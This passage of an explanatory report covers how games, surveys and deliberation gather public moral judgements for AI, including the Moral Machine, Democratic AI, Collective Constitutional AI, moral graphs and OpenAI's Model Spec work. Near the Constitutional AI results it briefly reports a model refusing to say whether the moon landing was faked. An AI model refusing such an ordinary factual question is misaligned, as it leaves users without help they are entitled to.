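effect = P(spared, with the feature) − P(spared, with the alternative)

Both probabilities are averages over all the other features. Suppose players answer the dilemmas about age like this:

| Who dies if the car stays on course | Players who spare the young | Players who spare the old |
|---|---|---|
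| The old | 78% | 22% |
| The young | 72% | 28% |

On average, players spare the young 75% of the time and the old 25%, so the effect of youth is 0.50. The same answers also show how much players prefer the car to stay on course. They choose this 78% of the time when the old are in its path and 28% when the young are, an average of 53%. They choose for it to swerve the other 47% of the time, so the effect of staying on course is 0.06. Both effects can be estimated from the same answers because random assignment puts each group in the car's path equally often.

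These invented figures are close to the real results, which were 0.49 for youth and 0.06 for staying on course. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The weaker preferences, in descending order, were for sparing pedestrians who cross legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and then for staying on course.

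The sizes of the effects depend partly on the design. In the dilemmas about age, one group was always younger. If half of these dilemmas had shown two groups of the same age, players could not have favoured the young in that half, and the effect of age would have been about 0.25. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that adding such dilemmas would halve the effects of most character features and increase the effects of staying on course, legality and being a pedestrian. The statement that age matters eight times as much as staying on course therefore holds only for this mix of dilemmas.

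### Differences between countries

The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three broad clusters, which differed mainly in how strong each preference was. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. Players in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Compared with players elsewhere, its players had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

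Some of the differences correlate with other facts about the countries. Players from countries with a stronger rule of law were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally, and players from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between executives and homeless people. These correlations are between whole countries, and estimates from small samples are imprecise. For example, 101 players who complete one session each answer about 200 dilemmas about age, which gives a margin of error of at least 0.12 on an effect of 0.49.

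By the time Awad and colleagues published their results, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age. The researchers argued that a government that follows this rule should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to avoid an older person, and should be ready to explain itself. They did not argue that governments should simply adopt the majority's preferences.

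### What players could not say

The Moral Machine's scenarios specify exactly who everyone is and who will die, whereas a real car has to act on uncertain guesses about both. Awad and colleagues accept that this certainty is unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The game also leaves out the most ordinary response, which is to stay in the lane and brake hard. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, people in another survey wanted a car to do this by default, whether or not it led to the best outcome.

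A more serious omission is that players couldn't say that a feature shouldn't count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Half had to choose which group a car should save, as in the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Among those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved women. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it.

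Bigman and Gray compare this with a game that forces players to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal racial bias, but they wouldn't show that people want cars to discriminate by race.

The Moral Machine researchers objected to the wording in a reply published alongside the criticism. The first two options said that the car would kill somebody, while the third mentioned only equal treatment. An equally accurate third option would say that the car kills children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had run a second study in which the third option was to decide who to save and kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was at least 16 percentage points lower than in the first study. Still, 92.6% wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The exception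 was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to save people who obeyed the law. The wording therefore explains part of the result, but not most of it.

The researchers also had unpublished data from sliders that players could set for each feature after the 13 dilemmas, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. The settings of 585,531 players matched the strong preferences in the dilemmas for people, more lives, the young and the law-abiding. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality, in line with the weak effects in the dilemmas. The results clearly differed only for social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality.

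The sliders are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because each one started at the position that the software had estimated from the player's own choices, which may have influenced where the player left it. The researchers found the same pattern in the sliders that players had moved, but a starting point can also affect how far people move a slider. The two teams agree that most people don't want cars to consider gender or status, but they still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment regardless of age.

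### Democratic AI

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play a game under two rules for sharing money and then vote for one, whereas the Moral Machine's players never experienced the results of their choices. The game was a public goods game with four players and the same multiplier of 1.6 as in the earlier example. One player received 10 coins every round, and the other three received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. A "referee" divided the pool according to a fixed rule.

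Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the three poorer players have 2 each and contribute everything. The pool of 11 coins grows to 17.6. The three standard rules in the experiment would divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian (in proportion to coins contributed) | 8.0 | 3.2 |
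| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal shares reward people who contribute nothing, and contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule removes that problem but preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back half of them. In the experiment, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone to share.

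The researchers looked for a more popular rule in four steps. They first recorded people playing the game, which produced about 4,000 sets of pilot data. Next, they trained neural networks to imitate these players by predicting each player's next contribution. They also needed the simulated players to vote. In the pilot data, the best predictor of a person's vote was how much they had received relative to their endowment, so the probability of voting for rule A over rule B was:

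P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.4 × (a − b)))

Here a and b are the player's total payouts under each rule, divided by the player's endowment per round. A player whose total payout is one round's endowment higher under A votes for A 80% of the time.

In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusted a rule to win as many of these simulated votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order, and voted between them. They then played four more rounds for money. The chance that a rule was used in these rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The researchers used the new data to improve the simulated players and repeated the process.

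The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. It won a majority against every rival:

| Rival rule | Voters | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on selfish simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
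| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The fourth rival shows why the human data mattered. The researchers trained it in the same way, but with simulated players that only maximised their own earnings. It gave most of the pool to the poorer players. When real people played, the richer players soon stopped contributing, and even the poorer majority did worse. When everyone had equal endowments, the two AI rules were about equally popular.

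The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. Compared with the AI's rule, they were less willing to pay a richer player very little and rewarded generous poorer players less. The comparison covers only groups in which the richer player had 10 coins and the others had 4.

### What winning the vote does not establish

The votes show which of two rules people preferred after trying both with real money, which is stronger evidence than a hypothetical answer. They don't show that the preferred rule is fair, because many people may have voted for the rule that paid them more. Votes followed payouts closely enough for the researchers to build their simulated voters on payouts alone.

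A majority can also outvote a minority with a legitimate complaint. Three of the four players in each unequal group were poorer, so a rule could win the vote by taking from the fourth. The richer player in this game could respond by contributing less, but many minorities outside the game have no such power. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest building protection for minorities into the training objective.

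The AI's rule only narrowly beat the strongest standard rule, the liberal egalitarian one, which got 45.5% of the votes. In the most unequal groups, the AI's rule got 47.4%, which was not reliably different from an even split. The participants were online workers in the United States and Britain who received their coins by chance. People may judge redistribution differently when they have worked for the money, or when the sum would change their lives.

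Participants learned the rules only by playing under them and didn't know that an AI system had designed one of them. Some might have voted differently if they had been given a written explanation of the rules or told who designed each one. The researchers present the method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives to consider and explicitly reject letting an AI system govern.

### Smaller projects

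The four newer games below ask the public about moral choices, but none has results comparable to those of the two large experiments.

DilemmaDash gives players a role, such as a doctor with one ventilator and two patients. They take about two minutes to choose, then see how other people answered. The project puts the same dilemmas to AI systems and plans to place people and models on one map of moral values. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's position on hidden scales from the pattern of their answers. The project's organisers promise an anonymised dataset and a research paper, but their account of it contains no results.

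The game's home page, *What do you really believe?*, also tells players that their choices help make AI systems reflect what people like them believe. This claim goes beyond what the organisers have shown, since they describe a public benchmark that a developer could use or ignore. The page also invites players to learn from how experts think about the dilemmas. That may be good for the players, but their later answers then partly reflect what the game has taught them.

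RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, wants to compare people's moral decisions with those of language models. In the game on its site *Culture Machines*, the player is a cosmic being who tells stories to a space traveller and chooses one of two endings. The characters include pregnant, old, large and athletic "Domonitos" and "Domonitas", much like those in the Moral Machine. The unfamiliar setting might make it harder for a language model to repeat what it has read about that experiment. The researchers promise a scientific article and public data in the *Consent Form*, but they don't seem to have published either yet.

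A British project on citizen-centric AI has built a game in which the player flies a rescue drone over a burning city. *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation* (Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the game's three kinds of dilemma. The player chooses between a building with many people and one with few, and decides whether to enter a restricted area such as an airport and whether to risk the drone in a building full of fireworks. The software then reports how closely the player's choices fit utilitarian, duty-based and virtue ethics.

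The game's labels for players' choices are doubtful. It treats flying into the fireworks store as a sign of bravery, but the player risks only a machine, and a utilitarian would make the same choice if doing so could save lives. A player might also avoid the airport out of caution rather than respect for rules. The paper contains no results from players, although the team planned to test the game with real users and compare it with questionnaires.

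*The Alignment Game*, from the GenAI Lab at Queensland University of Technology, teaches people how human feedback works and why the choice of trainers matters. The player rewards or corrects a simulated AI system's answers to ethical scenarios and watches its behaviour change. The player is then asked to imagine how someone with other values would have trained the system. Nothing in the game's description suggests that it collects answers for research or changes a real model.

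A game can teach players and collect data from them at the same time. For the data to be usable, the researcher needs informed consent, a stable set of questions, some knowledge of who answered and a way to identify careless play.

### Play compared with surveys and deliberation

Games can reach many more people than studies that recruit participants. The Moral Machine attracted about 750 times as many people as Bigman and Gray recruited, which made it possible to vary nine features at once and compare 130 countries. But its players were self-selected, and having more players doesn't correct for that.

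Suppose 60% of men and 80% of women support a rule, so that support in the whole population is 70%. If 70% of players are men, the game will show 66% support, however many people play. The analyst can give women's answers more weight, but this works only if the women who play have similar views to the women who don't. It also requires players to report their gender, and only 492,921 people completed the Moral Machine's optional demographic survey.

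Some evidence suggests that self-selection distorted the Moral Machine's results less than one might expect. Bigman and Gray surveyed samples that roughly matched the populations of two countries by age, sex and ethnicity. When they forced people to choose, their results closely matched the Moral Machine's overall results. Adding one answer option changed the results far more than replacing self-selected players with a survey sample. However, both countries are rich and English-speaking, and players in poorer countries may differ more from the rest of their population.

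Surveys get careless answers too. Bigman and Gray excluded 647 of about 3,000 participants in their main study for failing at least one attention check. Game players usually take part because they want to, but some may click through to the results page or try out shocking answers. Points can also distort choices, as in the stealing example. The Moral Machine avoided this by having no score, while Democratic AI used payments to make the decisions matter.

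A click or a questionnaire answer reveals little about a person's reasons. *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play* (2025) uses a role-playing game about digital privacy to try to draw out more detail. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o material from the game and a framework from anthropology, and it built a profile of each player's values. This takes much more effort per person than a choice between two options, and the model's interpretation can be wrong, so the researchers also had to check its output.

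In deliberation, people hear evidence and discuss a question before they answer, and they can change their minds or reject the options on offer. A group discussing the Moral Machine's dilemmas could have proposed that cars ignore gender, an option that two psychologists later added. However, far fewer people can take part in deliberation, and confident speakers may sway the rest.

Researchers can also use the methods in sequence, starting with a game to find which features influence people and where countries differ, then surveying a representative sample to measure support for specific policies, including ignoring a feature. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, some researchers on self-driving cars favour also combining the public's intuitions with expert judgement. Awad and colleagues hoped that their game would prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

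## From public judgements to rules that a model follows

Before a model can follow people's answers from a game, survey or assembly, someone has to group the answers, choose a rule for combining them and write the result as a norm. The developer then trains the model on the norm or adds it to the model's instructions, tests whether the model's behaviour has changed and reports back to the participants. The best-documented cases used surveys and online deliberation, not games, but answers from a game would have to go through the same steps. Among games, the Moral Machine produced estimates of preferences, and Democratic AI produced a rule for sharing coins.

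### Two ways to combine votes

Suppose 1,000 people vote on two proposed norms, and their voting patterns divide them into a group of 700 and a group of 300:

| | Support among the 700 | Support among the 300 | Overall support | Product of the groups' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 80% | 20% | 62% | 0.16 |
| Statement B | 58% | 58% | 58% | 0.34 |

A wins a majority count, because 620 people support it and 580 support B. This rule gives every person the same weight, so strong support in the large group can outweigh opposition in the small one.

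B wins when the groups' levels of support are multiplied, because low support in either group lowers the product. This rule favours options that every group accepts, and it gives the groups equal weight whatever their size. One more supporter of B in the small group therefore raises the product more than twice as much as one more in the large group.

The product also depends on how the analyst divides people into groups. If the same people formed two groups that each gave A 62% and B 58%, A's product would be 0.38 and A would win under both rules.

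Multiplying the groups' support rates also doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across the groups. Suppose 30 disabled people oppose a norm that the other 970 people support. If they are spread evenly, support is 97% in each group and the product is 0.94.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The first full case began in 2023, when the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in decisions about technology, asked Americans to choose rules for a chatbot. The Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* treats the exercise as an alignment assembly, a process in which members of the public help decide how an AI system should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the method and results.

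The team recruited a sample of US adults that roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. It excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot study without this filter had produced poor data. The paper reports 1,002 participants, although the two opinion groups in its results add up to 1,094.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The team supplied the first 21 statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

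The team cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates and any that were hateful, unintelligible or irrelevant. It counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a new set of principles can't give a model a way to report anything. That is true, but removing the statement meant that the public's view on whether a model should report crimes played no part in the result.

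Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by the product of the groups' support, which they call group-aware consensus:

GAC = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here each p is the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees with the statement. The researchers took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas. Anthropic's own constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, has the same number, and the researchers matched it partly to reduce the risk that training would fail.

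The cut-off was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed about 85% support in each if support was equal, and at least 72% in the less favourable group if it wasn't, so neither A nor B would have qualified. Estimates near the cut-off are rough because each statement received at most 139 votes on average, about 50 of them from the smaller group. A figure of 85% in that group has a margin of error of about 10 points.

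Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) sets out the result. About half of its concepts also appear in the company's own constitution. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

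The team used Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a written principle. These choices train a reward model, much as human comparisons do. The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, with everything else the same.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
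|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo rating | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, Elo rating | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The 22-point gap is small, equivalent to the model with Anthropic's constitution winning 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the measure harmlessness in their text but harmfulness in their table, so it isn't certain which model the raters found safer.

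The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. The test asks questions that the given facts can't settle and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes to answer them. The public constitution's emphasis on objectivity may have made the model more likely to answer that it couldn't tell. Its answers to political survey questions were also two to three points less like those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, possibly for the same reason. Huang and colleagues think the model declined to give an opinion more often.

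These results show that researchers can use a publicly sourced text to train a usable model, but not how closely the model follows the text. The researchers had no direct measure of that, and according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. In one suggestive example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out differences between the models, so such examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

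### Moral graphs

Ranking statements by broad agreement can favour statements too vague to guide anyone. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, cite the public constitution's instruction for the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities". In their alternative, moral graph elicitation, people say what they pay attention to when making a choice, and then which of two values is wiser in a particular situation.

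They tried it with 500 Americans who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do. The others were about a boy who wouldn't do his homework and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol in January 2021.

GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a good answer should take into account. If someone began with a slogan about abortion, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made and what had mattered in those choices. The interview produced a "values card", a short list of things to look for. One person might want to help the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and another might want to help her find someone with more life experience. Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card.

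Next, participants read stories in which a person moved from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a highly ranked value. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, D benefits from both judgements. In the abortion case, the value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion rose to the top as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone choosing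 the experts, though the evidence is one value that came up in about 13 interviews.

Participants seemed satisfied. When they saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% said its position was fair. They also rated the process higher on questions about legitimacy than participants in two comparison exercises on Polis rated theirs.

It is less clear that the arrows represent the participants' own moral judgements. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write the stories so that each change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that readers may have been responding to the storytelling. They could test this by having GPT-4 write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change and checking whether people reject it. They also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so the 89% doesn't measure whether people would find a model's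 behaviour fair.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI looked for places where the public disagreed with the Model Spec, a document that already governed its models. The study involved about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained the rankings.

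OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read. The model's rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences. Running the same model without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributes.

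The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposals. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes to the text and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes. The researcher recognised that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But one person can't read hundreds of thousands of rankings.

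OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) reproduces one of the adopted changes, which revised the wording on political content. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the preferences OpenAI did not adopt concerned erotica and political content tailored to particular audiences.

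OpenAI defends itself by arguing that people who judge one answer at a time can't see some risks. A tailored political message may look harmless, but a model that writes millions of them could manipulate an election. Participants also judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional reliance on a model. This is a good reason not to adopt their first answers automatically. But OpenAI could have explained the risks and asked them again, and it didn't check the final proposals with them either.

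### What laboratories and governments did in 2026

Anthropic consulted far more people in 2026 than in 2023, but on broader questions. It reports that it asked 52,000 Americans about their hopes and concerns and surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. In the American survey, Anthropic found little division by party, region or education on most questions, and found that people wanted AI companies to be accountable. A company can learn from such findings what worries people, but much more work is needed to turn them into rules that a model could follow.

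Anthropic also held talks with clergy, philosophers and civic leaders, which it hopes "might inform" Claude's constitution. When it published a new version in January, it described the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. None of these consultations gives the public a formal vote on the text.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that any employee can propose a change to the document and that staff from several departments approve the final version. Public feedback is one of several sources of changes. OpenAI also released a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible. The company says its models don't yet fully follow the document, partly because training can lag behind new wording and because a model may behave differently in situations that training didn't cover. A change to the text that the public supports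 therefore may not change how the models behave.

Governments have made more progress in using AI to consult the public than in asking the public how AI should behave. Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026) describes a study of cases from 22 countries, in which AI tools translate contributions, summarise comments or help run discussions. One case is a 2024 Finnish consultation on Polis, in which more than 18,000 people took part. No government appears to have required a developer to follow norms that the public chose. The campaign group Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation to be central to international AI governance, and in July it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

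### The dispute over legitimacy

Whoever picks the questions limits what the public can decide. OpenAI selected every prompt in its study, and Anthropic asked people to choose rules for a chatbot, not whether or how fast to build more powerful ones. In the Anthropic study, Huang and colleagues did let participants write their own statements, and people in a pilot without example statements were often confused and went off topic. That confusion justifies giving people examples, but not leaving the larger questions to the company. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) wants a citizens' assembly, independent of both laboratories and governments, to consider how fast AI development should go.

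The companies can also overrule the answers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, says that Claude's constitution makes it very clear that Anthropic decides. The article adds that such a thorough document can appear to settle questions that should stay open to public debate.

In reply, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can understand and argue about a list of principles much more easily than thousands of choices by paid raters. Anthropic argues that publishing the constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. Both replies are sound, but neither shows that people can change the rules as well as criticise them.

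One argument for letting experts overrule a vote is that participants may not know about a serious risk. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining the public's will with expert knowledge. A company that keeps a veto can at least publish its reasons for each refusal, so that outsiders can see whether it rejects proposals because they are dangerous or inconvenient.

In Anthropic's exercise, a principle needed strong support in both opinion groups, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* understates the safeguard when it describes the exercise as a kind of rule by the majority. But the groups came from voting patterns, and the researchers couldn't check how the principles fared with racial minorities because the survey company's tools didn't let them include race. In the exercise's favour, the public added a principle on disability that Anthropic's own constitution lacked, and the resulting model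 showed less bias against disabled people.

The hardest question is whether consultation shifts any power. Huang and colleagues draw on the idea that people may accept rules they disagree with if the process that produced them was fair. Participants in their process had equal votes on the statements, but Anthropic alone decided whether to use the result. The exercise had some effect on the company's products, since Anthropic later chose to add a principle on disability rights from it to the constitution for Claude 3.

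Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, argues that consultation can rebuild trust in institutions that many Americans no longer believe can manage AI. It could do so without changing who makes the decisions, which worries the critics. A company gives up some power only if it has committed to act on the result or would face consequences for refusing.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes that, to qualify for federal contracts, a developer would have to train a model on one of three constitutions chosen by a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. The council would serve for two years and make its choice after a three-month briefing. It would choose from texts submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures.

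Developers could still decline and give up the contracts. They would also keep a good deal of influence, because they could submit constitutions and industry experts would help prepare the briefing. But they couldn't choose the winners, which would give the public more power than any of the company-run exercises did.

### Records for a game-based process

A game can add another link that outsiders need to check, between what players do for points and what they think an AI system should do. Suppose players run a shop with an AI assistant, and most have it tell customers when the shop has overcharged them. A developer then writes the norm "Tell people about mistakes that cost them money" and trains a model on it. An auditor would need these records:

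| Stage | What to record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Play | The version of the game, the options and their order, the points at stake | Whether the points or a missing option produced the choice |
| Players | Recruitment, consent, background, exclusions, reasons for choices | Who is missing and whether players understood the purpose |
| Combining | Each choice, the method of grouping, the results under other rules | Whether another reasonable rule would change the winner |
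| Writing | Every edit and every discarded proposal, with reasons | Whether the norm goes beyond what players chose |
| Approval | Who accepted, changed or rejected the norm, and why | Where the company overruled the players |
| Training | The data or instructions, and the model before and after | Whether anything else changed at the same time |
| Testing | Both models' answers to the same new situations | Whether behaviour changed as intended |

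The norm in this example is much broader than the players' choices. The players decided what a shop assistant should tell a customer, but the norm would also apply to a model that notices a mistake in a user's favour while helping with a tax return. The developer should record that an editor generalised from the players' choices, then ask players whether they agree with the broader norm.

The developer should also publish the choices, as Anthropic's team and OpenAI did with their data, so that outsiders can repeat the count. Records that could identify a player may have to go only to an independent auditor.

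The link from the norm to the model's behaviour is the hardest to document. Klingefjord and colleagues want users to be able to trace any response back to the values behind it and the people who endorsed them. In their demonstration, software picks values cards for each turn of a conversation and gives them to the model. Users can see which cards the model received, but it may have answered as it did for other reasons. Once a model has been trained on a norm, the norm's effect is spread through its parameters along with everything else it has learned, so nobody can reliably trace an answer back to a particular vote.

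A developer can still measure the norm's overall effect by training two copies of a model, one with the norm and one without, as Huang and colleagues did with whole constitutions. If the norm appears only in the instructions, the developer can run the same model with and without it, which takes very little compute. The test should use situations that appeared in neither the game nor the training data. The original players could then compare the two sets of answers, without knowing which was produced with the norm, and say which is closer to what they meant.
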